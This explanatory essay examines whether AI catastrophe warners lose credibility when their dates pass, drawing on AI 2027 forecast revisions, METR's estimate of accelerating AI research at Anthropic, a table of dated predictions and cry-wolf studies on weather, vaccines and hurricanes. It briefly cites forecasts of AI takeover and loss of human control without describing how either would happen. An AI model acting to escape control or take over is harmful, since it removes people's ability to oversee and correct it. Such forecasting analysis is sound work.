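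In July the team raised its overall estimate to about 75 percent, and in August to between 70 and 90 percent, depending on the method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also lists predictions that failed. China had not merged its AI projects, as the scenario said it would, and security at the leading American companies was weaker than predicted. The largest error was in predicting how much the public would think about AI, although the team suspected that it had chosen a poor survey question.

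### The speedup at Anthropic

In November 2026 the forecasts jumped again. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many AI tests and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the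 current acceleration.

Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company's reason was that the information could help other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it disclosed that there were redactions.

Doubling the overall pace requires a much larger speedup in researchers' work. Ajeya Cotra, who is at METR but did not work on the report, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Better AI comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods, so if only the methods improve faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. New methods require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the work has to speed up by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries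 also run out sooner when research goes faster, which brings her estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12. Cotra says her figure could be substantially too high or too low, and it depends on a very simple model, but it explains why people who follow the subject took "twice as fast" so seriously.

From METR's report, the AI 2027 team inferred that AI alone was speeding up research by a factor of 1.7. In August even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had given that speedup less than a 4 percent chance. In the February grading, the research speedup had been far behind the scenario's schedule. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it was now five months ahead.

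All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately and substantially slowed development. Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of reaching that milestone before 2029 at 50 percent. The team's estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 percent.

The original scenario could still be wrong. The team published quickly, warned of possible modeling errors and named METR's report as the biggest single influence on its new dates. A forecast that can move this far because of one report about one company could move back. Mowshowitz, who takes the danger seriously, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50 percent. Still, January 2026 was too early to conclude that the 2027 date had failed.

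### Other people's dates

The AI Futures Project is unusual in publishing so much detail. Most dated claims are a sentence or two, often without a probability.

| Who and when | The claim | Kind of event | Stated probability | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good, 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century | Capability | "more probable than not" | Missed |
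| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", with the end of the human era shortly after | Capability, then the end of the human era | None | Missed |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2001 | Self-improving AI "going critical" between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010" | Capability | None | Missed |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2020 | The "point of no return" by 2030 | Loss of control | "something like 50%" | Open |
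| Anthropic, 2025 | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Capability | None | Open |
| Buck Shlegeris, 2026 | AI preventing people from living normally within a year | Disaster or severe disruption | "maybe 20%" | Open |
| Paul Christiano, 2026 | Potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months | Loss of control | None reported | Open |

The three oldest dates come from The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website. It collects only failed predictions, so it can show that people have named wrong dates since the 1950s but not how often AI forecasts are wrong. Its verdicts also need checking. For example, it attributes another failed date, 2021, to Yudkowsky based on a 1996 essay, but the passage it quotes contains no year.

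The archive also lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Its objection is that there are now more radiologists. That would refute a claim that AI would replace radiologists, but hospitals might still employ them even if software could read scans better. Hinton contributed to the confusion by adding that people should stop training radiologists.

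How badly a forecast missed can depend on what happens later. Vinge predicted superintelligence within thirty years. If it arrives in 2028, he will have been about five years early, and his forecast will look fairly accurate compared with those of experts who thought it was centuries away. His forecast will have been wrong if superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2090.

Anthropic's claim will be the first of the open capability predictions to fall due. By "powerful AI" the company means systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work on their own for days or weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an essay from late 2025, proposes counting the prediction as clearly wrong if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't automate AI research, remote scientific work or most remote white-collar jobs. Anthropic gave no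 probability, so the essay assumes about 50 percent.

The essay gave Anthropic's prediction only about a 6 percent chance of being right, based mostly on trends from 2025. It also sketched the progress needed for the prediction to come true, with AI making research engineers about five times faster by September 2026. That autumn, Anthropic's staff were reporting a speedup of 12 times. Self-reports tend to be generous, and the staff's figure may cover more kinds of work than the essay's, but the 6 percent estimate predates this evidence.

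Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave his warning in a November 2026 podcast, and the wording in the table is Mowshowitz's summary. "Potential takeover" could mean a 5 percent chance or a 60 percent chance, so if people are still in charge in November 2027, nobody will be able to tell from those words how much credibility he should lose.

So far, hardly any of the dates people have named for an AI disaster have passed. Vinge's is the closest example. Premise 2, that the named year will pass without disaster, is probably true for 2027. Mowshowitz thinks humanity could realistically pass the point of no return that year, but probably won't. The premise is much less certain if people forget the disaster and remember only a claim that some very capable AI would arrive by 2027, because that claim could easily turn out to be true.

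### Forecasters who expected too little

Collections of famous predictions give the impression that AI is always late, partly because bold claims about the near future get more attention than predictions that little will change. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs what it calls "the loudest public predictions". Of the five claims settled by August 2026, only one was a hit, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

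Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked at a wider range of people and came to the opposite conclusion. He compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by AI experts, the general public, company leaders, superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly the only ones who were too optimistic, and their forecasts would have been fairly accurate if you had taken "six months" to mean six to 18 months.

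Some of the errors were very large. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of hard math problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. It reached 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026.

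AI 2027 has been quite accurate compared with the other predictions, and Todd calls it one of the most accurate forecasts. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was in fact earning around $65 billion.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he had assumed it might fall back to the older trend. He also misread how test scores grow. They tend to follow a curve on which a rise from 2 to 4 percent represents as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent, so a model that has just doubled a very low score may soon make a much larger gain.

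These results are not fully independent, because a forecaster who missed the faster trend would have been too low on mathematics, coding and revenue all at once. Todd may therefore have counted one big surprise several times. Eighteen months is also a short period. Most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now, which suggests that people can underestimate how fast AI will improve without underestimating how fast it will change the world.

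That gap matters most for predictions of catastrophe, which combine a forecast of when dangerous AI will exist with an estimate of what will happen if it does. Suppose a forecaster thinks superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and, if it does, a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by then. Her overall estimate of catastrophe by that date is 20 percent. If fast progress persuades her that superintelligence by 2030 is 80 percent likely, her overall estimate rises to 32 percent. None of the forecasts Todd scored bears on the 40 percent figure, so she could have an excellent record on benchmarks and still greatly overestimate or underestimate the danger.

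METR's work shows that faster AI progress can coincide with a low risk of catastrophe. On the day it reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the models Anthropic had in mid-July. METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but it agreed with the company that the risk of their causing a catastrophe was low.

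## How people judge a forecaster who turns out wrong

Nobody can yet measure how much trust AI warners will lose if their dates pass without disaster, but psychologists have run laboratory experiments with similar forecasts, about icy roads, volcanoes, shares and vaccines. These experiments are the most direct test of premise 3, that people will trust a warner less once the named year has passed without disaster. By Bayes' rule, a warner who gave a 20 percent chance of disaster should lose only a little trust if none happens, and the experiments give some idea of whether people judge warners that leniently.

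### Sixty nights of icy roads

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, used a game about salting roads to study the effect. Students managed a road maintenance company through 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and the company paid a $5,000 penalty if it had not salted and the temperature fell to freezing, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20 percent. A computer program advised most of the students on whether to salt, and many of its warnings were false alarms.

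The researchers varied the chance of freezing at which the program recommended salting. The threshold was 10 percent for some students and 20, 30 or 40 percent for others. The temperature fell to freezing on 18 of the 60 nights. LeClerc's doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the full results.

| Chance of freezing that triggered a warning | Warnings | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Freezing nights missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance score |
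|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The compliance score compares the students' decisions with those of students who received no advice. A score of 1 means the advice made no difference.

Students whose program had a false alarm ratio of 68 percent trusted the forecasts less and followed the advice less than those whose program had a ratio of 64 percent. According to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), the researchers considered the effect moderate and thought false alarms might be a "subtle contributing factor" when people ignore weather warnings. They analyzed results from 354 students, who played for course credit and the chance of a few dollars.

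But the students who heard more false alarms were also getting worse advice. Lowering the threshold from 20 to 10 percent produced 11 extra warnings, nine of them false. Acting on all 11 would have cost $11,000 and saved $10,000 in penalties. Some of the students' reluctance may therefore have been good judgment.

The program with the fewest false alarms did no better. It missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights, and on average its advice had no influence on what students did, even though they gave its forecasts the highest trust ratings. People can evidently say they trust a source without following its advice. The smaller change of raising the threshold from 20 to 30 percent made no significant difference to trust or compliance, although in Roulston and Smith's model a higher threshold could help.

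Telling students the probability of freezing worked better. With the threshold at 20 percent, it raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20 and trust from 2.42 to 2.83, though the rise in trust was not quite statistically significant. With the threshold at 10 percent, the program recommended salting almost every night, and trust rose only from 2.29 to 2.38. Stating the probability may not help much when warnings are that frequent.

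In an earlier version of the game, LeClerc gave some students a run of inaccurate forecasts followed by a run of better ones. These students lost trust during the inaccurate run and did not regain it when the forecasts improved.

These results suggest that giving a probability, such as "a 20% chance of AI catastrophe by 2030", should reduce the trust a forecaster loses if no catastrophe happens. But the students saw how dozens of warnings turned out, while this forecast would have only one outcome. The game is a better guide to what happens to someone who issues a new warning every year.

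Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, looked more closely at why the number helps. They had 240 students play 100 rounds of a similar game, with no story about roads. In one version, students could pay 75 tokens to avoid the risk of losing 100. Most took the risk if they had no forecast. In rounds when paying was the better choice, students paid 62 percent of the time if they received only advice to pay, and 88 percent of the time if they saw the probability instead.

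In a study by Bolton and Katok, each forecast that pointed the wrong way, whether a false alarm or a miss, made students less likely to let the next one change their minds. This effect was more than 50% larger for students who received advice without a probability. Such advice sounds certain, so people are more likely to feel misled when it turns out to be wrong. In a second study, the researchers explained to some students how they had worked out the advice, but this did not make up for leaving out the probability.

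Bolton and Katok think that people who lose confidence in a forecast fall back on whatever they would have done without one. If they are right, most people who stop believing AI warnings will go back to ignoring the subject.

### Being wrong once

A dated prediction about AI is usually one forecast with one outcome. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018) tested this kind of forecast on 291 people recruited online. The participants read about a volcano erupting near a city. A volcanologist described the chance that the lava would reach 3.5 kilometers as "unlikely", as a "20% likelihood", or as both, in either order. Before and after learning that the lava had gone beyond that distance, participants rated how knowledgeable the volcanologist seemed and how far they trusted him to give complete and unbiased information.

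The forecaster who turned out wrong lost credibility however he had worded the forecast. He lost the most if he had said only "unlikely" and the least if he had given only the number. He lost significantly more if he had put the word before the number, as in "unlikely (20% likelihood)", than if he had given the number alone.

Two more experiments, with 243 and 246 people, used a forest fire or a flood instead of the volcano. A range of 10 to 30 percent protected the forecaster as well as a single figure of 20 percent did, and narrowing the range to 15 to 25 percent made no significant difference. The choice between words and numbers had no clear effect on what people said they would do, such as evacuate the city or pay more for home insurance.

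The researchers' explanation is that "unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening. In other experiments, people asked to complete a sentence about an "unlikely" outcome tended to choose one that had never occurred. If listeners hear the word as "this won't happen", they will naturally feel let down by the forecaster when the event happens.

In each of these forecasts, something happened that the expert had said probably wouldn't. Someone who gives a 20 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030 has not made that mistake if nothing happens, because he gave an 80 percent chance of no catastrophe. The findings apply more directly to his critics. If a catastrophe happened, an expert who had assured everyone that it was "unlikely" would probably lose more credibility than one who had said 20 percent.

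In *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty* (2017), the same researchers also tested the opposite failure, in which a "likely" event does not happen, as in a confident false alarm. Forecasters who gave a number kept no more credibility than those who said "likely". Somebody who thinks catastrophe is likely by 2030 should therefore expect to lose about as much credibility if it does not happen, whether he says "likely" or gives a percentage.

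Collins and Mandel (2019) included the case that matters most for cautious warners, which neither of the papers above covers: a forecaster gives an event a low probability and it doesn't happen. They asked 258 people in one experiment and 601 in a second to imagine consulting a financial adviser about a company's shares. The adviser said a substantial rise was "unlikely" or "likely", or gave it a chance of about 20 or 70 percent (25 or 75 percent in the second experiment). Participants imagined following the forecast and then learned what had happened to the price.

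The adviser who had called a rise in the shares "unlikely" got more credit than the one who had given it a 20 percent chance when the shares did not rise, but less when they did. Whether an adviser said "likely" or "70 percent" made no difference.

Collins and Mandel explain this by whether a phrase draws attention to the event happening or to it not happening. "Unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening. "A 20% chance" is more ambiguous and may even suggest that the event will happen, because the speaker has bothered to mention a chance. Listeners judge a forecaster more favorably when the outcome matches what his wording seemed to suggest, even if the words and the number were supposed to mean the same thing.

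By this account, if 2030 passed without a catastrophe, someone who had warned of "a 20% chance by 2030" would get less credit than someone who had called catastrophe "unlikely". But his credibility shouldn't be much lower than if the catastrophe had happened. In the first experiment, being right or wrong made a large difference to an adviser's credibility except when he had given a low number. People seem to have understood that someone who says 20 percent is not making a strong commitment.

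Saying "unlikely" would have its own disadvantage, because a warner who means 20 percent cannot know what his listeners will take the word to mean. In the second experiment, participants who heard it put the chance at 48 percent on average.

In the same experiment, before learning the outcome, participants rated how clearly the adviser had recommended investing or not investing. Clear advice raised his credibility if it turned out well and lowered it if it turned out badly. After Collins and Mandel accounted for this, his credibility had almost no relationship with how far his probability was from the actual outcome. People were judging the advice they thought they had heard, even though the adviser never told them what to do.

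People who warn of AI catastrophe often tell others what to do. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 20 percent and calls for a halt to AI development is giving clear advice as well as a probability. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, listeners may decide that the advice was bad and ignore the 20 percent. This is an extrapolation from one story about shares, in which nobody's life was at stake, and the researchers suggest that threats to life might produce different results.

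### Announcements that new evidence contradicted

The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers a more realistic setting, because officials were making announcements that later evidence might overturn. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022), Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues ran an experiment on 328 British adults in November 2020, before the effectiveness of the new vaccines was widely known. Half read an announcement in which a government representative confirmed that a vaccine was 60 percent effective. The other half read that it was between 50 and 70 percent effective and that the data did not allow a more precise estimate. Everyone then read that, according to the best research, the figure was nearer 40 percent.

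Both announcements were wrong, and both groups lost trust in the representative. The group that had read the confident version lost more, by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect. Their intention to get vaccinated also fell further. Until they saw the new research, the group that had read the cautious version trusted him as much as the other group did.

The cautious version differed from the confident one in several ways, including the range, the explanation and phrases such as "hopefully", so it isn't clear which difference helped. Participants also encountered only one contradiction, a few minutes after the announcement, while imagining that a week had passed.

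Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2024), in *When evidence changes*, found much the same with 800 people. A fictitious health authority announced that a new vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle, and later evidence showed a link. According to Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), the authority lost less trust if it had admitted some uncertainty at the start, and explaining the reason for the uncertainty did no apparent harm. In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, people's trust in an artificial teammate that gave them bad advice also fell less if it had told them how uncertain the advice was.

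On average, hedging doesn't seem to make public figures look weak before any evidence arrives, though they often worry that it will. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 experiments and found no overall effect on trust. The wording may still matter. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, people trusted the information less when they were given a vague statement that uncertainty existed than when they were given a numerical range.

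For AI, the confident announcement corresponds to "it will happen by 2030", and the cautious one to "a 20% chance by 2030, and here is why I can't be more precise". If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, that would contradict only the first statement, so the difference in lost trust might be larger than it was for vaccines, provided listeners notice that a 20% chance allows for this outcome.

Whom people blame also matters. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) found that a human expert's failure lowered all eight of participants' ratings of him but did not significantly lower their trust in the AI system that had assisted him. The study did not test whether the two effects differed in size. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), an adviser's errors reduced trust in him and willingness to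 use him again, and help from an AI system made no significant difference. Batteux and colleagues describe an earlier investment experiment in which people trusted a forecaster less after his precise predictions failed but did not pull out of the investment. People might likewise stop listening to a particular person who warns about AI but keep worrying about AI.

### Blame for a justified warning

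Suppose you can bet on a die roll, winning $10 if it lands on four and losing $1 if it doesn't. The bet is worth taking because you would gain about 83 cents per roll on average, even though you would lose five times out of six. If you lose and then decide that taking the bet was a mistake, you are showing outcome bias, because you already knew the odds and learned nothing new about them by losing.

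Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Crying wolf: Warning about societal risks can be reputationally risky*, used this example to explain why a sensible warning can damage the reputation of the person who gives it. Their paper covers ten studies with 5,342 participants. In one, judges and lawyers considered a decision to warn less justifiable if the danger had not materialized than if it had. Judges and lawyers are supposed to be good at judging people by what they knew at the time, so other people probably wouldn't do better.

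Bayes' rule shows that it is fair to trust a forecaster somewhat less after a year passes without the catastrophe he warned of. The loss of trust becomes a bias when listeners already know what he knew when he gave the warning, or when they stop trusting him entirely because an event he gave a 20 percent chance did not happen.

In another of the ten studies, the danger did not materialize, and people found the warner more trustworthy and less blameworthy if he had said how likely he thought it was. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a forecast of "a 20% chance by 2030" that is followed by no catastrophe, and its result favors giving the number. Collins and Mandel's adviser got less credit for a number than for the word "unlikely", but a warner who wants people to act probably wouldn't use that word. If he gave no number, he would more likely say that AI could kill everyone by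 2030.

### The reluctance to warn

People expect this blame, and it makes some of them keep quiet. Caviola and colleagues asked 397 Americans to imagine being experts on biological risks who believed there was a 5 percent chance that a very dangerous virus would emerge within three years. The virus would kill millions without a vaccine, and the experts could recommend spending $10 billion on one that would prevent all the harm. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their willingness to give the warning at 4.56 if they would be publicly named and 5.25 if they could stay anonymous. They were also much more worried about blame when they would be named.

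Most of them were still fairly willing to speak. But even a small reluctance is hard to defend when so many lives are at stake. If the virus would kill two million people, a 5 percent chance of it amounts to 100,000 deaths on average, so a $10 billion vaccine would cost $100,000 per expected death. A false alarm would waste that money and embarrass the expert. If he stayed silent, he would avoid the embarrassment, and probably nobody would ever find out that he had said nothing.

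People are more afraid of being blamed for a warning when it is less likely to come true. In one study, 539 Americans considered a storm with either a 1 percent chance of killing 100 million people or a 99 percent chance of killing one million. The expected number of deaths is about the same, but participants were more afraid of being blamed for warning about the unlikely storm and more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously.

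The researchers then gave a similar choice to 500 AI experts who had published at leading machine learning conferences. The experts imagined warning society and the government about two risks from advanced AI over the next five years, one unlikely but severe and the other likely but more moderate. They were asked to treat both as equally important to prepare for. They worried more about being criticized for raising the unlikely risk, with an average rating of 3.56, compared with 2.96 for the likely one. Because the situation was imaginary, the study can't show how many of them have kept quiet in practice. But it suggests that the public may hear less from experts about small chances of catastrophe than those experts think it should.

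People were also more reluctant to warn if they would be the only one doing so or if the danger was speculative. Someone who points at an asteroid that everyone can see is safe from blame, because nobody has to rely on his judgment. Most early warnings about AI, by contrast, came from only a few people, who had no disaster to point at.

In a computer simulation, Caviola and colleagues found that people who think a danger is very likely, or who don't much mind criticism, can speak first and make it easier for others to follow. This may help explain why premise 2 looks so plausible. If people who would say "5 percent" stay quiet, the public will mostly hear from confident people, whose dates will look worst if nothing happens. Their embarrassment could make cautious people even less willing to speak.

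Katja Grace, in *how much should the ideal person cry wolf*, suspects that people who see real risks from AI keep them to themselves because a false alarm might leave their movement with too little credibility to warn of the next danger. The philosopher Huw Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, writes that scientists who raise catastrophic risks may face disapproval both for holding unconventional views and for being doomsayers. He argues that wrongly dismissing such a warning is, by definition, extremely harmful. Forecasters interviewed for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) worried that mistakes would lead people to dismiss reliable forecasts too. One of them pointed out that people might also accuse a forecaster who turns out to be right of having caused the event.

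The fear of looking foolish may usefully discourage people who have no good reason for alarm. But the fear these studies measured depends on how likely the danger is to occur, so it may also discourage people who have strong evidence of an unlikely danger.

### Expired AI dates

No published experiment seems to have tested how people judge a forecaster after the predicted date of an AI catastrophe passes without one. The study of AI researchers measured their fear of criticism, and the experiments with AI assistants measured reactions to bad advice.

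Researchers could test this before 2030 by inventing a warning from 2016 about the year 2026. They could give different groups different versions, such as a flat claim, a 20 percent chance and a warning without a date. They could then tell all participants that 2026 had passed quietly and ask whether they would listen to the same person again, or to someone else with a similar message.

Until someone does, the results from volcanoes and vaccines should be treated with care, because participants in those experiments had never heard of the forecaster. Most people who follow the AI debate already have opinions about the warners and the companies, which can change how they hear a forecast. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, expected that admitting uncertainty would reduce trust in a source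 more among people who already believed what it was telling them. If the same is true of AI, "a 20% chance" might disappoint people who are already frightened and reassure skeptics that the speaker is reasonable.

AI would also have changed by the time the predicted date passed. An eruption either reaches the city or it doesn't, but mass layoffs or a serious accident could still happen in a year without an AI catastrophe, and listeners might count those partly in the forecaster's favor.

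The biggest difference between these experiments and real forecasts is probably memory. Participants read the forecast and learned the outcome within minutes, and Collins and Mandel reminded theirs of the exact wording first. Someone who hears "a 20% chance by 2030" in 2026 could forget the probability over the next four years.

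## Whether false alarms reduce response to hurricanes and other disasters

Real disaster warnings avoid some of the problems with laboratory experiments because they concern people's own homes, come from services people already know, and may be months or years apart. They are the best available test of premise 4, that people who trust a warner less respond less to later warnings, including warnings from someone else. Researchers who have looked for this effect after hurricanes, tornadoes, wildfires and air raids disagree about whether it exists and how large it is.

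### Two hurricanes that missed South Carolina

In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for Hurricane Bertha and then Hurricane Fran. Both came ashore in North Carolina instead. *Crying Wolf: Repeat Response to Hurricane Evacuation Warnings* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) reports a survey of coastal residents that began less than two weeks after Fran. Dow and Cutter surveyed people outside supermarkets and discount stores, including 271 in the South Carolina towns of Hilton Head and Myrtle Beach.

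Evacuation rose from 42 percent for Bertha to 60 percent for Fran, though you might expect it to have fallen if Bertha's false alarm had made people complacent. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fran was the stronger storm. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether even more people, perhaps 70 percent, would have left for Fran if Bertha had never happened.

About three quarters of the people interviewed did the same thing in both storms. Asked about the next hurricane, 21 percent said they would stay, but only a few of them gave earlier false alarms as a reason. Most thought their homes were safe, or at least safer than anywhere else. And 81 percent of this group had stayed at home for both storms, so they can't have been reacting to two wasted trips inland. Dow and Cutter concluded that "crying wolf" had played only a minor role.

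In her notes on the results, Dow describes a significant fall in officials' credibility. Only 6 to 8 percent of residents named the governor's office as their most reliable source, compared with 15 to 18 percent for the Weather Channel. Almost half of the residents said that leaving next time would depend on the circumstances, but fewer than 2 percent of this group mentioned an official order as one of them. Residents could think poorly of the governor's warnings and still evacuate, because they could watch the storm's track for themselves. This is a problem for premise 4, which assumes that response falls when trust does.

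### Escaping by luck

A hurricane that turns away at the last moment is a false alarm for the town it misses, but it may also be a near miss. The decision researcher Robin Dillon, in *Close encounters*, defines a near miss as an event in which someone has good reason to expect a disaster but escapes by chance. When the wolf ran off before the villagers arrived, that was a near miss too, though they thought there had been no danger.

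Near misses can make people less careful. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) reports experiments in which participants who read about earlier near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance. This was true of both the general public and people with a particular interest in risk and natural disasters. In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to evacuate at varying probabilities of hurricane damage, and the near-miss information still had a strong effect.

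A near miss doesn't always have this effect, because people can interpret it in two ways. Suppose some trees stop a mudslide just short of a house. The owner may decide that the house is in a safe spot, or that only the trees saved it. Dillon found that people take more precautions when a description of the near miss draws attention to the harm it almost caused. She thinks near misses change how dangerous an event seems more than how likely it seems.

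The homeowner has become less afraid of mudslides, but he may still fully trust whoever forecast this one, so this is not quite the cry-wolf effect. He will be about as hard to persuade to leave next time as if he had lost that trust, but an apology for the forecast would not help.

For *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (2024), de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues surveyed 871 people in flood-prone parts of Florida as the hurricane approached in 2019. The storm came close but never made landfall there. When the researchers questioned 255 of the same people several months later, average worry about flooding had fallen slightly, from 2.6 to 2.4. The other measures, including how likely people thought a flood was, had not changed significantly.

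Some of that fall in worry would have happened anyway once the storm had passed. The survey measured beliefs, not precautions, so it can't show whether anyone later stayed at home when they should have left. Still, the change was small, and people who had lived through a near miss seem to have judged the odds much as they did before.

### Tornado warnings and casualties

About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. The share varies from place to place, so researchers can check whether people respond less where false alarms are more common.

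In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) analyzed tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, they killed and injured more people in areas with higher false alarm ratios. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, roughly a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and injuries by 14 to 32 percent. They also estimated that the fall in the national ratio over the period reduced deaths by 4 to 11 percent.

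Casualty figures have the big advantage of not depending on anyone's memory or good intentions, but they don't show what the victims did. People may have died because they ignored a warning, or because they lived where shelter was hard to find.

*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) examined how false alarms might lead people not to respond to later warnings. The study combined a large regional survey with the National Weather Service's records of warnings and tornadoes. Residents' experience of errors partly explained how accurate they thought the warnings were. Those who thought the warnings inaccurate trusted the service less, and those with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves after a hypothetical warning.

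This is very close to the process that premises 3 and 4 describe, but an effect can shrink a great deal over several steps. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 percent of a change carries over at each step, from errors to perceived accuracy, from perceived accuracy to trust, and from trust to response. Less than 3 percent of the original change would reach the response.

Lower trust in warnings can also make people more careful. Tornadoes that arrive without warning reduce trust too, but nobody would expect them to make people ignore the next siren. In an online experiment described in Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, participants paid for less protection if their forecasts were prone to false alarms. Participants whose forecasts often missed bad seasons paid for more, even when no bad season was forecast.

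### What people did when the siren sounded

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned households after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, usually within a few weeks, and asked what people had done. They completed 804 interviews. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. By the study's estimates, raising a county's ratio by 10 percentage points would cut the odds of taking any action by about 18 percent, and the odds of sheltering instead of doing nothing by about 39 percent.

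The residents seemed unaware of how many false alarms they received. About 65 percent rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, although more than half of all warnings were false in most of the areas. A county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict its residents' ratings after the researchers controlled for other factors, and the ratings did not predict what people did.

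False alarms may affect people who aren't counting them. Someone who has gone down to the basement several times for nothing may be slower the next time without knowing why. But the 804 people lived in only 17 areas, and everyone in an area had the same false alarm ratio, so some other difference between the areas could have produced the result. Two of the 17 events were false alarms, which would have raised the ratios in their counties. People there may also have done less because they could see less to be afraid of. Trainor and colleagues urged "significant caution" about this finding and asked others to test it.

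Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, ran a larger test and did not find the effect. Their four online surveys in 2016 covered 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States, where tornadoes are especially deadly. Neither a county's false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people took protective action. As in the earlier study, residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and the false alarm ratio they perceived did not correlate with the actual one. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to protect themselves.

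The wording of the questions may explain that last result. Lim and colleagues asked how frequent false alarms were, not what share of warnings were false. Someone who hears sirens every few weeks will remember many false alarms, and may also have more practice at taking shelter.

### Why the tornado studies disagree

| Study | Measure of false alarms | Measure of response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
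| Simmons and Sutter | Actual local ratio | Deaths and injuries | More casualties where the ratio was higher |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Perceived accuracy, partly explained by actual errors | Stated response to a hypothetical warning | Weaker response, through lower trust |
| Trainor and colleagues | Actual and perceived | Reported action in a recent event | Less action where the actual ratio was higher, but no effect of perception |
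| Lim and colleagues | Actual and perceived | Reported action after an alert | No effect of the actual ratio, and more action where people perceived more false alarms |

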